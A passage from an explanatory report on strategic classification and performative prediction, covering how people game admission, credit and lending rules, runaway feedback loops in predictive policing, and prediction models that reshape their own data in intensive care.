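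Counting only what qualified people spend to pass can understate the harm to them, because it omits those who are shut out. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) uses this measure, by which the cutoff of 60 looks better when half of the qualified people have no coaching, because their spending falls from $50,000 to $25,000. Milli and colleagues had earlier defined "social burden" as the least a qualified person would have to spend to pass, whether or not she spends it, so it includes the people without coaching.

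Unequal access also stops retraining from settling. Refitting raises the cutoff from 50 to 53, but so many honest applicants then fall below it that the next refit returns it to 50, and the cycle repeats. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, Jagadeesan and colleagues found in 2021 that stable rules exist in such models under natural assumptions if everyone games, but no longer exist once some fraction of people do not.

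Jagadeesan and colleagues also objected to the assumption that people respond with perfect rationality. They found that, among a broad class of assumptions about behaviour, this one leads to the optimal rules with the highest social burden. If the college's applicants in fact bought at most six points each, a cutoff of 60 would needlessly reject 40 qualified applicants. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, adds that people seldom know the full rule, though most of the literature assumes that they do. But Hardt and colleagues point out that secrecy isn't a dependable defence, because details leak and outsiders can infer the rule from its decisions.

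The college could do better by making its decision less sensitive to the score. Suppose it admits applicants by lottery, with a chance that rises steadily from zero at 44.5 points to certainty at 55.5. Each extra point is then worth about $91 to an applicant in that range. Coaching costs more than that per point, so nobody buys it. The lottery makes 27.5 mistakes on average instead of 50, and the number doesn't depend on who has access to coaching. Braverman and Garg argued in 2019 that random decisions can improve accuracy and reduce spending on manipulation. The drawback is that the college turns away about 14 qualified applicants by chance while admitting others with the same scores.

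### Why a designer should underuse the data

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, analyse the same trade-off for graded decisions, such as the size of a scholarship. Each person has a natural score, which the designer wants to know, and a gaming ability. In the simplest version of their model:

reported score = natural score + weight × gaming ability

decision = weight × reported score + constant

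The same weight appears in both lines because people game more when a point brings them more. If everyone is equally able to game, everyone adds the same amount and the designer can subtract it, much as the college did by raising its cutoff to 60. If that ability varies, the designer can't tell whether a high reported score comes from a strong applicant or a skilled gamer.

Frankel and Kartik give an example in which natural scores and gaming abilities vary equally and are unrelated. Their formula gives the errors below, where 1 is the error from treating everyone alike regardless of score. In each case the designer has subtracted the average amount of gaming.

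| Rule | Weight on the reported score | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the score | 0 | 1.00 |
| Fitted to old records | 1 | 1.00 |
| Stable | 0.68 | 0.317 |
| Optimal | 0.59 | 0.289 |

The rule fitted to old records encourages so much gaming that it predicts no better than ignoring the scores. Retraining changes the weight on the scores from 1 to 0.5, then to 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, and eventually to 0.68, where the rule is the best fit to the data it produces. Lowering the weight slightly from there barely worsens the fit but immediately reduces gaming. Lowering it to 0.59 adds 0.031 to the error because the designer is underusing the scores, but removes 0.059 because the scores contain less gaming. The designer is again steering people, this time away from gaming.

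The designer has to resist refitting the rule. Once people have adapted to a weight of 0.59, their scores are more trustworthy, so refitting would give a weight of 0.74. If the designer adopts it, the gaming returns. A bank that routinely retrains its credit model would therefore lose the benefit of the lower weight. Competition creates a similar problem, because a bank that deliberately underuses credit data is at a disadvantage against banks that use them fully. Frankel and Kartik suggest that a government might have to intervene in such a market.

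*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) shows that gaming can improve predictions if the ease of gaming is correlated with the outcome. For example, if the applicants who learn test technique fastest are also those who would do best at college, coaching widens the score gap between strong and weak applicants. Frankel and Kartik's advice to underuse the data can also reverse if the designer cares enough about gaming ability itself.

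### Scores with many features

Most real scores combine several features. Hardt and colleagues showed that the problem can still be reduced to choosing a single cutoff if each set of features has a price and moving to another set costs the difference, or nothing if the new set is cheaper. Going from 50 books to 100, for example, costs the price of 50 books. A person who wants to be accepted looks for the cheapest set of features that the rule accepts. The designer loses nothing by also accepting everyone whose features cost at least that much, and so only has to choose a cutoff price. To do this, the designer tries each possible cutoff on past cases and counts the mistakes that would result if everyone within reach of the cutoff moved to meet it.

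With enough past cases, this method gets as close as the designer likes to the lowest error that any published accept-or-reject rule can reach. That error may still be high, because the rule separates people only by how hard their features are to acquire, which may have little to do with whether they are qualified. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects to the method's assumption about how hard features are to acquire, which implies that, for any two sets of features, changing one into the other takes no effort in at least one direction. If one borrower has ample savings and a short job history, and another has the reverse, at least one of them could acquire the other's profile with no effort.

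Hardt and colleagues proved that, without the assumption, even finding a rule close to the optimum is NP-hard in general, so probably no method can do it quickly for large populations. This is true even if the designer knows who is qualified and how hard it is for each person to change. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) therefore also considers local optima, which are rules that only have to be better than similar ones.

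Hardt and colleagues tried their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assigned a value to how much a spammer would lose by changing each of 15 features. A spammer can easily lengthen a message, for example, but loses revenue by removing the link it was meant to spread. They then simulated spammers who responded to the published filter and whose losses differed from those the method assumed. The method was more accurate than a standard classifier even when the spammers gamed the filter only a little. The test shows that the method tolerates some error in the assumed losses, but the simulated spammers followed the same theory the filter was built on, so it can't show whether real spammers act that way.

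Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, asks how much weight each feature should get. In one of his examples, a consumer can lower her credit utilisation, the share of her credit limit in use, by spreading her spending across several cards, which doesn't reduce her risk of default. In Ball's model, the most accurate score gives some features less weight than a stable rule would, to discourage gaming, and gives others more, to keep the score correct on average. A feature loses more weight if people differ more in their ability to distort it. It also loses more if it is more informative about the borrower, presumably because it would otherwise carry the most weight and attract the most gaming. Ball assumes that the ability to distort features is unrelated to quality, which rules out the case where gaming helps prediction.

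Ball's model also includes a way to resist refitting. A separate company, such as the credit-scoring firm FICO, sees the features and gives the bank only a score. The bank would weight the features differently if it saw them, but it can't recover them from the score. Under similar assumptions, Ball finds that a bank that can commit to a rule without such a company should put even less weight on each feature.

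Making a score harder to game can increase gaming, according to Gans and Kominers in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*. If the score sets a price, such as a wage or an interest rate, and gaming accounts for most of its variation, making it somewhat harder to game leads the market to rely on it more. A higher score then brings a larger reward, so people game more. They find no such effect where the score decides who gets one of a fixed number of places.

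### Rewarding improvement

An applicant can also reach the cutoff by learning the subject, which makes her better qualified. Some researchers therefore propose using only features that cause the outcome, so that people can raise their scores only by improving. Podimata calls the other features proxies, because changing them does not change the outcome. Frankel and Kartik contrast their own model with work by Kleinberg and Raghavan, in which the effort people make in response to a rule can itself be valuable.

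Designers of such a rule have to know which features cause the outcome, and records of past cases often can't settle that. Children from homes with many books may do well at school because they read the books, or because parents who value learning both buy books and help with homework. Both explanations fit the same records, but rewarding families for having books would improve schoolwork only if the first is true. Miller, Milli and Hardt argue in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) that any method that successfully encourages improvement must involve some causal modelling, even if its designers never describe it that way.

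The designer can gain some of this knowledge by changing the rule. In *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (2020), the designer publishes a new rule each round and observes people's features after they have responded. Suppose a college gives school attendance more weight for one year's applicants than for the next. If the first group attends more and later does better, attendance probably helps, provided the two groups were otherwise alike. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) notes that earlier methods of this kind work only for regression, where the designer predicts a number, and not for decisions to accept or reject.

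Even a feature that causes the outcome may be easy to fake. Loan applicants, for example, can borrow money from relatives for a week to make their savings look larger. People near a cutoff may be especially inclined to fake a feature. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models a choice between gaming, which is easier but may fail, and improvement, which is harder but certain to work. In the model, people close to the cutoff choose to game because they have a good chance of passing that way.

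The other objection is that a score limited to causes discards useful information. A history of paying phone bills on time may predict loan repayment without causing it. People can change most features with some effort or expense, so banning everything gameable would leave little to predict with. For a designer who cares only about accuracy, Frankel and Kartik's result supports giving a gameable feature less weight instead of banning it. In their example, dropping the score raises the error from 0.289 to 1, though the increase would be smaller if other good predictors remained. People also can't change some causes, such as age, which affects the risk of heart disease.

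Much of the disagreement is about what the rule is for. A lender that only wants to know who will repay has reason to keep using phone bills, while a school that wants pupils to learn has reason to give up some accuracy for better incentives. Miller, Milli and Hardt add that the distinction between gaming and improvement often reflects a moral judgement. Podimata's examples of strategic behaviour include retaking a standardised test, which could be gaming or improvement.

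### Searching for the optimal rule

So far the designer has known what people give up to change and what they gain from it. Without that knowledge, she has to explore how the data change under many different rules. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) describes this as usually much harder than finding a stable rule.

The college could make small trial changes to its cutoff, as in the method Lee and Zrnic analysed. If every applicant can buy coaching, each point added to the cutoff, up to 60, removes ten mistakes, so comparing neighbouring cutoffs leads to the optimum that retraining missed. If only half can buy it, all cutoffs between 50 and 60 do equally badly, so comparing them doesn't show which way to move. In general, the method is reliable only if the error has a single low point, since it may otherwise stop at a poor one.

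Small changes limit the harm of any one trial, but they still burden applicants and take time. If the cutoff rises from 50 to 51, the 90 unqualified applicants each need coaching for another point, and ten qualified ones need coaching for the first time. The college must also wait for applicants to adapt before it can judge the result. With 20 weights to adjust one by one, it would need 20 such trials to choose a single step.

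Where small steps could get stuck, the designer has to try rules that differ more widely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method by Jagadeesan and colleagues (2022) that borrows from research on "bandit" problems, in which a gambler must find out which slot machine pays best by playing them. A designer learns more from each trial than a gambler does, because she sees all the resulting data and can calculate the error any other rule would have made on them. The other rule would produce different data if deployed, but its error can differ from the calculated one by at most *L*ε times the distance between the two rules. As before, ε is the sensitivity of the data and *L* limits how fast the error changes with the data.

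Suppose the current rule has an error of 0.20 and a candidate would have an error of 0.50 on the same data. If *L*ε times the distance between them is 0.10, the candidate's error after deployment would be at least 0.40, so the designer can discard it without deploying it. But she needs a trustworthy upper limit on ε to do this, and analysts seldom have one. She may also need many deployments. When people respond noticeably to the rule, halving the average excess error under Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's guarantee can take eight times as many deployments for a rule with one adjustable number, and about 4,000 times as many for a rule with ten.

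The excess error in this guarantee is prediction error, which leaves out much of the harm the trials do to people. If the college tried a cutoff of 70, it would reject 100 qualified applicants, even if all of them could buy coaching. They would lose their places whether or not the college learned anything useful. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention limiting exploration to guard against such harm as a direction for future work.

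The designer can avoid many of these trials by fitting a model of how people respond and calculating the best rule from it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that Lin and Zrnic (2024) divided the resulting error into two parts. One comes from limited data and halves when the designer has four times as many observations. The other comes from the model's mistaken assumptions, and more data can't remove it. The bandit method doesn't have the second error, but it learns so slowly that a somewhat wrong model can do better when data are scarce.

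If the college assumes that everyone can buy ten points when only half can, it will publish a cutoff of 60 and reject 50 qualified applicants. Data on more applicants won't help as long as the model treats them all alike. The designer also needs evidence of how people respond before fitting the model, and ordinary deployments may provide little if the rule has hardly changed. For *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, researchers hired participants to game parts of a model and measured how much they changed their behaviour for different rewards. The burden of those trials fell on people who had agreed to take part and were paid.

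## Simulations of credit, policing and hospital care

Researchers can also study responses to a decision rule without recruiting participants. They assume how people would react and simulate later rounds of decisions, often starting from real data such as loan records, police reports or hospital admissions. The assumed reaction largely determines the result.

### Credit

Perdomo and colleagues tried out their convergence theorem on the records of 18,357 borrowers, 45% of whom had defaulted. Their simulated bank predicts default from ten features with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. Borrowers can change three features: how much of their available credit they use, how many credit lines they have open and how many property loans they hold. Changing these doesn't affect whether they default, so any change they make only games the prediction.

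Each borrower wants a lower predicted risk, but the cost of changing a feature grows with the square of the change. The borrower's best compromise is

new value = old value − ε × weight of the feature in the score

where ε is the sensitivity from the theorem. Features are in standard deviations, a unit based on how much borrowers typically differ. If a feature has a weight of 0.1, everyone shifts it by a thousandth of a standard deviation when ε is 0.01, and by eight standard deviations when ε is 80. Perdomo and colleagues simulated both values.

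Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. In a version with only two features, where the optimal rule could also be found, retraining ended close to that rule for a small ε and swung back and forth for a large one. The theorem covers very little of this range. With the penalty added to the error, γ was about 0.054 and β was at least 2, so the theorem requires ε to be below about 0.027. Only one of the values tested, 0.01, met this condition.

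Everyone in this simulation shifts by the same amount, so a bank that knew ε could reverse the shift and recover the original data. The simulation therefore tests whether retraining can keep up with a uniform shift, but not the harder problem the college faced, where only some applicants could game the rule.

### Patrols in Oakland

Some police departments use predictions to decide where to send patrols, and the crimes that patrols find become data for the next prediction. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, studied this loop with drug-crime records from Oakland, California. They used an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime-prediction software. Each recorded crime raises the algorithm's predicted rate in the same place, and the effect fades with time. Every day, the squares on the city map with the highest predicted rates get extra patrols. The Markup (2021)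 points out that the study did not examine predictions that PredPol had made for a police department.

Lum and Isaac estimated where drug users lived in Oakland by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's make-up. Drug use was spread fairly evenly over the city, but police had made about 200 times more drug arrests in two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods than elsewhere. Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm for each day of 2011 and found that it would have exposed black residents to targeted patrols at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups.

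That result includes no feedback, because the simulated patrols didn't add anything to the records. Lum and Isaac then assumed that recorded crime rises by 20% wherever a targeted patrol goes, and fed the extra crimes into later predictions. The predicted rate in the targeted squares exceeded the rate elsewhere by more than it had without the extra crimes.

If patrolling a square raises its recorded crime by 20%, that can be enough to keep every later patrol there. Suppose two squares each have 10 recorded crimes a month, and the department patrols whichever had more the month before. If it happens to patrol the first square once, that square records 12 crimes against 10, so the patrol returns there every month after that, even though the gap in the records never exceeds 20%.

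Some readers objected that people don't always use drugs at home, so the comparison with where users live might be unfair. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that roughly 65% of the incidents concerned possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. She added, correctly, that the feedback result doesn't depend on the estimate of drug use. It does, however, depend on the 20%. Perdomo and colleagues describe the opposite response, in which extra patrols deter crime. If a patrol prevented two of a square's ten crimes and found no additional ones, the square would have eight recorded crimes, and the department would send the patrol to the other square the next month. The Oakland records cannot show which response is more realistic.

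### How a lead in the records grows

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out mathematically when such a loop runs away. In their simplest model, an officer visits one of two districts each day and records any crime she finds there. The chance that she visits a district equals its share of the crimes recorded so far. This is equivalent to drawing from an urn with balls of two colours, one for each district. The officer draws a ball to choose the district, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour if she finds a crime.

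Suppose North and South have equal crime, each starts with one recorded crime, and every visit finds one more. The first days might go like this:

| Day | Recorded so far (North, South) | Chance of visiting North | District visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 50% | North |
| 2 | 2, 1 | 67% | North |
| 3 | 3, 1 | 75% | South |
| 4 | 3, 2 | 60% | North |
| 5 | 4, 2 | 67% | North |

North owes its lead to chance. Each new crime changes the shares less as the records pile up, so the split settles at a level that depends partly on early luck. From this starting point, every long-run split is equally likely, so there is an even chance that one district ends up with more than three-quarters of the patrols. If the department starts with more records, the long-run split depends more on those records and less on luck. With 60 old records for North and 40 for South, North's long-run share averages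 60%, even though the two districts have equal crime.

In this model, one district gets all the patrols only if crime is unequal, but the difference can be tiny. Ensign and colleagues prove that if a visit finds a crime 10% of the time in one district and 11% of the time in the other, the second district eventually gets every patrol. But if both districts start with 10 recorded crimes and the officer makes one visit a day, the second district needs almost 800 years, ignoring chance, to reach two-thirds of the visits. Over any realistic period, chance and old records affect the patrols more than the one-point difference in crime does.

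The process is faster if old records expire, because each new crime then counts for more. PredPol's algorithm gives old crimes less weight, so Ensign and colleagues also simulated an urn in which each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day. They started with the 609 and 379 incidents recorded in Oakland's two busiest districts, and assumed 3.69 and 2.82 drug-use incidents a day, respectively. If patrols were proportional to crime, 56.7% would go to the first district. Over 1,000 simulated days, its share of patrols climbed towards 100%. Even when crime is equal across districts, a district can lose its last record, and it then never gets another visit.

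Residents' reports limit the runaway, because people call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. Ensign and colleagues derive a formula for the long-run split when the department uses both reports and the crimes that patrols find. For Oakland's busiest district, the formula gives these shares of the patrols:

| Weight on residents' reports | Compared with the second-busiest district | Compared with a randomly chosen district |
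|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 78% | 86% |
| 50% | 60% | 66% |
| 100% (true share of crime) | 57% | 61% |

Ensign and colleagues stress that reports cannot remove the error entirely. But if the reports are accurate, giving them 50% weight reduces the error to between 3 and 5 percentage points. If the two districts have equal crime, giving the reports any weight leads to an even split in the long run.

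### Correcting for where patrols went

To remove the remaining error, Ensign and colleagues discard some of the crimes that patrols find. The more likely a patrol was to visit a district, the more likely they are to discard what it found there. Suppose two districts have equal crime, North gets 90 of every 100 visits and South gets 10, and each visit finds one crime. If the department keeps each North record with 10% probability and each South record with 90% probability, it ends up with about nine from each, which correctly reflects equal crime. Residents' reports don't need this filter, but the department has to give full weight to reports from the district that the patrol did not visit.

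In the urn simulations, this correction brought the shares of patrols close to the true shares of crime. Ensign and colleagues also applied it to the data going into PredPol's algorithm, which they retrained each day on the previous 180 days. The correction kept the results near the right share, though still noisy, whereas they had varied wildly between runs without it.

Some of the noise may come from the filter, which throws away about 82 of the 100 records in the example. The department could instead keep every record and give less weight to those from districts it visits often. Either method requires every district to have some chance of a visit. A department that always patrols the top-ranked squares, as in Lum and Isaac's simulation, finds no crimes elsewhere to give more weight to.

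The correction also relies on patrols finding crime, and residents reporting it, at the true rate. Suppose North and South have equal crime, but people in South trust the police less and report half as much crime. A department that used only reports would send two-thirds of its patrols to North. The filter wouldn't fix this, because it corrects only for where patrols went. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might fail if the assumption about reporting is wrong.

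### Intensive care

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, simulated prediction models on the records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, in the first five days (ACP Internist, *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time*, 2023). The researchers tried a range of assumptions about how often doctors would act on a warning and how well the resulting care would work.

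The models were compared at a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that each had to flag 90% of the patients who went on to suffer the outcome. They could still differ in specificity, the share of the remaining patients they did not flag. After one round of retraining, the specificity of the model for death fell by between 9% and 39%. Doctors had saved some of the patients with the most worrying signs, so in the new records those signs were followed by death less often. A model retrained on these records gives those signs less weight, so it must flag more patients to catch the same 90%.

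Using one model can also distort the data used to build another. When the researchers built a new model to predict death after the hospital had started using one to predict kidney injury, the new model's specificity was 8% to 15% lower. *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, published by Mount Sinai, where several of the researchers work, explains the mechanism with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If a model helps doctors prevent sepsis, it also prevents some deaths. Analysts who later build a model to predict death therefore work with records that the sepsis model has already changed, even if they know nothing about it.

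When the hospital used both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. Once a doctor has acted on one warning, the patient's condition may have changed, which would make the other prediction out of date. The hospital could take new measurements before using the second model, but Mount Sinai notes that this can be costly or impractical.

The ranges are wide, presumably because the researchers varied doctors' behaviour and the effect of care so much. Vaid and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals seldom know either in advance. Hospitals may also be unable to work out either one from outcomes after deployment. If deaths in a flagged group fall by a quarter, doctors may have acted on half the warnings with a treatment that prevents half the deaths, or on all the warnings with a treatment that prevents a quarter of them. The researchers found no method of updating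 the model that worked in every setting, and suggest hospitals may have to record when a model has been in use.

### When a better method gives worse predictions

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) shows that refitting a score can make a danger look harmless, as in this report's first hospital example. In the paper's example, a score correctly links a drug to emergency admissions, so doctors take patients off the drug. If analysts then refit the score using the lists of medicines from before that change and the admissions from after it, the score understates the drug's danger.

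They also invented a population of patients to show that a better statistical method can make matters worse. Each patient's risk depends on the sum of two features. If the sum is 0, the risk is 50%. At 1 it is 73%, and at 3 it is 95%. The first score is crude: it assigns a risk of 73% to everyone with a positive sum and 20% to everyone else. Doctors then change one feature by

3 − 6 × predicted risk

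A patient with a predicted risk of 73% improves by 1.4 units. One with a predicted risk of 20% gets worse by 1.8 units, because Liley and colleagues assume that doctors have limited resources and move care from low scorers to high scorers. Two patients who started out almost alike end up far apart:

| Sum of features | Original risk | Predicted risk | Risk after the doctors respond |
|---|---|---|---|
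| −0.1 | 48% | 20% | 85% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 73% | 21% |

The analysts now replace the crude score with logistic regression, which suits the original data perfectly. If doctors had never responded, the switch would have cut the average gap between predicted and true risk from 12.4 to 5.6 percentage points. But the gap grows to 19.7 because the analysts fit the model to data from after the doctors responded. Logistic regression can only predict a risk that steadily rises or falls with a feature, whereas the actual risk now drops sharply where the sum passes zero. A manager who compared the two scores in use would probably go back to the crude one.

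Even a perfect refit would not solve the problem. It would assign a risk of 21% to new patients like the one in the second row, so doctors would move care away from them and their risk would rise to 86%. Over successive refits, their predicted risk would be 21%, 86%, 11% and 92%. Liley and colleagues prove that whether the predictions settle depends on how much the resulting risk falls for each point added to the prediction, measured near the one prediction that would come true. If it falls by a point or more, the predictions eventually alternate between two values. For these patients, it falls by about 1.5 points. If doctors could change the feature by at most one unit instead of three, it would fall by about half a point, and the predictions would settle.

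One remedy they propose is to keep using the old score and apply the new one on top of it. For flu, a health service would keep vaccinating people based on the original risk assessment and use the new one to decide who needs further protection. In some simulated cases, this gradually brought everyone to the same level of risk, but in others the predictions became chaotic. This proposal is in a part of the paper that was not peer reviewed. They also suggest a holdout group, for whom nobody calculates the score.

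### Accuracy that comes from withholding treatment

Accuracy can also improve because a rule harms patients. In the radiotherapy example of van Amsterdam and colleagues, this happened with a treatment that worked better for the patients who lost it. Their numerical experiments showed that it can also happen when a treatment helps everyone to a similar, moderate degree.

Suppose a hospital gives two groups of equal size a treatment that doubles everyone's odds of survival, and 60% of the first group and 40% of the second survive. The hospital then runs short of capacity and reserves the treatment for the first group, which a model predicts will do better. Survival in the second group falls to 25%. The model's ranking accuracy is the chance that it predicted a better outlook for a randomly chosen survivor than for a randomly chosen patient who died, counting a tie as half. This accuracy rises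 from 60% before the change to 68% afterwards, because 15 more patients in every 100 of the untreated group die.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their two-group setting, this measure never falls if the treatment helps everyone and the hospital reserves it for patients with a good outlook. This holds however well the model ranked patients before deployment, so a test on old records can't rule out the problem.

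Such a rule can also keep a hospital from noticing that treatment has improved. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a hypothetical example about ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital withholds ECMO from patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, including some stem-cell transplant recipients. Without the machine, even fewer of them survive. If ECMO later improves enough to help these patients, the hospital can't learn this from its own records, because none of them receive it.

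### How strong are real responses?

A simulation can show that a failure is possible and how strong a response would have to be to cause it. In Liley and colleagues' example, refitting starts to oscillate for patients near 50% risk once doctors can change the feature by two units or more. A hospital could use a calculation like this to decide what to measure before it refits a score, but it would still have to make the measurement. Lum and Isaac assumed a 20% increase to see what would follow if patrols found more crime, but they had no data on how much more real patrols find.

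*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on performative prediction, notes that researchers have also demonstrated most of the proposed remedies only on theoretical or synthetic cases. For example, Ensign and colleagues' filter recovers the true crime rates in a simulated city where patrols and residents are assumed to record crime accurately. Finding out whether it would do so in Oakland would require measuring how officers and residents there behave.

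## The Kenya experiment: a rule fitted to anticipate gaming

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, studied how 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi responded to decision rules that paid them money. They first paid participants to change single habits, such as how many texts they sent, to measure how easily they could change each one. They then used these measurements to fit rules that account for gaming in advance, and compared them with standard rules. As far as they know, nobody had tested such gaming-adjusted rules in the field before.

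The experiment imitated digital credit, in which an app decides how much to lend applicants based on how they use their phones. At the time, about 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan. Borrowers have reason to learn which behavior gets them larger loans. In 2015 Bloomberg reported that a fraudster had spent several months using 30 SIM cards to work out one lender's rule, then took $30,000 in a day. Designers usually keep such rules secret and retrain them, or leave out features that look easy to fake. Leaving features out treats each one as either impossible or effortless to change, but most are somewhere in between.

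### Fitting a rule to the behaviour it will cause

The strategy-robust rule comes from a model of how each person will respond:

1. The rule is linear. It pays *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ and so on, where each *x* is a feature, each *b* is its weight and *a* is a constant.
2. Each person has a natural level of every feature, which is what she would do if no payment depended on it. Moving a feature *d* units from that level costs her *cd*²/2, so the first few extra texts cost little and each further one costs more.
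3. Moving the feature also raises her payment by *bd*. She stops when one more unit would cost as much as it brings in, which happens at *d* = *b*/*c*.
4. The designer therefore expects each feature to be at its natural level plus *b*/*c*, and chooses *a* and the weights to minimise the average of

[right payment − *a* − sum of *b* × (natural level + *b*/*c*)]²

Ordinary least squares uses the same formula without the shift *b*/*c*. Because the shift depends on the weights, the formula that includes it gives the performatively optimal linear rule, as long as the model of behaviour is right. Perdomo and colleagues assumed the same kind of response in their credit simulation, but with a single strength for all borrowers and features.

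If everyone finds a feature equally easy to change, the designer can offset gaming by lowering the constant, as in Frankel and Kartik's model. The weights have to change only when *c* differs between people.

Suppose the right payment, in dollars above or below the average, is 2 × texts sent + 1 × callers, where "callers" means the number of different people who phone someone. The two features are unrelated, and both are measured in standard deviations from the average. Texts are the better predictor but are easy to fake, while nobody can fake callers. If the rule gives texts a weight of *b*, a quarter of people don't react, half raise their texts by *b*, and a quarter raise them by 2*b*.

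| Rule | Weight on texts | Weight on callers | Squared error in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 | 1 | 24 |
| Standard, minus the average gain from gaming | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Texts left out | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Robust | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

Under the standard rule, the groups add 0, 2 and 4 units to their texts and gain $0, $4 and $8. Under the robust rule, they gain $0, $1 and $2, and the designer lowers the constant by $1 to offset the average gain. Under this rule, gaming adds 0.5 to the error, and underusing the texts adds 1. The designer does better by halving the weight on texts than by dropping them. If people with many callers also tended to send many texts, the robust rule would shift some of the weight taken off texts to the number of callers.

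Björkegren and colleagues simulated a harder case with three features, where half the people could game the rule ten times as easily as the rest. Ordinary least squares had a squared error of 0.25 on the original data and about 4,200 in use. Retraining on the latest data still alternated between two poor rules after 1,000 rounds. The robust rule had an error of 7.3 on the original data, worse than least squares, but only 6.9 in use.

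Retraining looks better if the designer keeps all the earlier data. In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) report that this reduced the error to 10.1 in the third round and eventually to 7.2, close to the robust rule's 6.9. So in this simulation, the robust rule's main advantage is that it avoids the first two deployments, which had errors of about 4,200 and 1,500.

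### Measuring what people can change

Participants installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use, from calls and texts to battery level. Each week the app offered them a "challenge". During the first 19 weeks, some challenges required nothing, so the researchers could see people's natural behaviour. The others paid a random rate for one randomly chosen behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every call received, and a few deducted money instead. This randomness let the researchers attribute average differences in behaviour to the payments.

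These differences give the cost *c*. If a reward of 1 cent per text leads people to send 29 more texts a week, then *c* is 1/29, or about 0.035. The last column of the table shows the weekly response that each estimated cost implies for a person of average gaming ability.

| Behaviour | Estimated cost *c* | Extra actions at 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Text sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Text received | 0.037 | 27 |
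| Text sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | 18 |
| Call made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Call received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Call to or from someone not in the contact list | 1.93 | 0.5 |
| Different person who texts the participant | 6.04 | 0.2 |
| Plugging in the phone to charge | 9.39 | 0.1 |

The number of texts was much easier to change than the number of calls, which cost more to make. The number of texts received was nearly as easy to change as the number sent, presumably because people answer texts. Making the number of texts vary from day to day was much harder than sending more of them. The difficulty estimates depend on the unit, so comparing one call with one second of average call length means little. The highest estimate, for spending an extra percentage point of one's time near the research office, was above 180 billion, which effectively means that people showed no measurable response.

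Many of the individual estimates are imprecise. In a simpler analysis, each cent of reward per text led people to send about 25 more texts, but the standard error was 16. Taken together, though, the results leave little doubt that people changed the behaviours they were rewarded for. Rewarding one behaviour could also affect others. Paying people for missed incoming calls, for instance, also increased the texts they sent, perhaps because they texted friends to ask for a call. Most estimates of these side effects were too uncertain to use, so Björkegren and colleagues assumed that changing one behaviour made it no easier or harder to change another.

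Participants also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour. Those who described their technical skills as advanced found it 9% easier on average. A person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as one at the 10th.

### Standard and robust rules in use

In the final phase, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app guessed that they were, say, high earners. The experiment randomly varied whether the app used a standard or a robust rule, and whether it disclosed the rule. Participants with a disclosed rule saw the formula in words and could use sliders to see how much they would earn with different numbers of calls and texts. The others saw only the target and the reward.

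The standard rules came from LASSO, a version of least squares that penalises large weights and drops features that add little. Every rule used at most three features so that people could read it on a small screen. The standard rule for identifying high earners paid 0.63 cents for each call made and 0.07 cents for each text received, and deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent. The robust rule paid almost as much for each call, 0.54 cents, but deducted only 0.11 cents for each text sent. It did not use the total number of texts received, and it deducted 0.12 cents for each text sent or received in the evening.

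People were bad at guessing hidden rules. Across all targets, 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour under hidden rules went in the unrewarded direction. Under disclosed rules, 75% went in the rewarded direction, though few of the individual changes were statistically significant.

The researchers measured error as the typical gap in dollars (the square root of the average squared gap) between what the app paid a person and what it would have paid based on her true income or other target characteristic. The next table compares the errors that the model of behaviour predicted with those that occurred.

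| | Hidden, standard | Hidden, robust | Disclosed, standard | Disclosed, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, model prediction | 3.57 | 3.58 | 3.88 | 3.59 |
| Income, realised | 3.55 | 3.53 | 3.68 | 3.48 |
| All targets, model prediction | 3.66 | 3.74 | 7.78 | 4.02 |
| All targets, realised | 3.78 | 3.71 | 4.64 | 4.13 |

The main result, in the last row, is that when participants knew the rule, the robust rules' average error was 51 cents, or 11%, lower than the standard rules'. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.021). For income alone, the realised difference was 19 cents, but it came from only 90 weekly observations under the standard rule and 74 under the robust one, and chance could easily explain it (*p* = 0.495).

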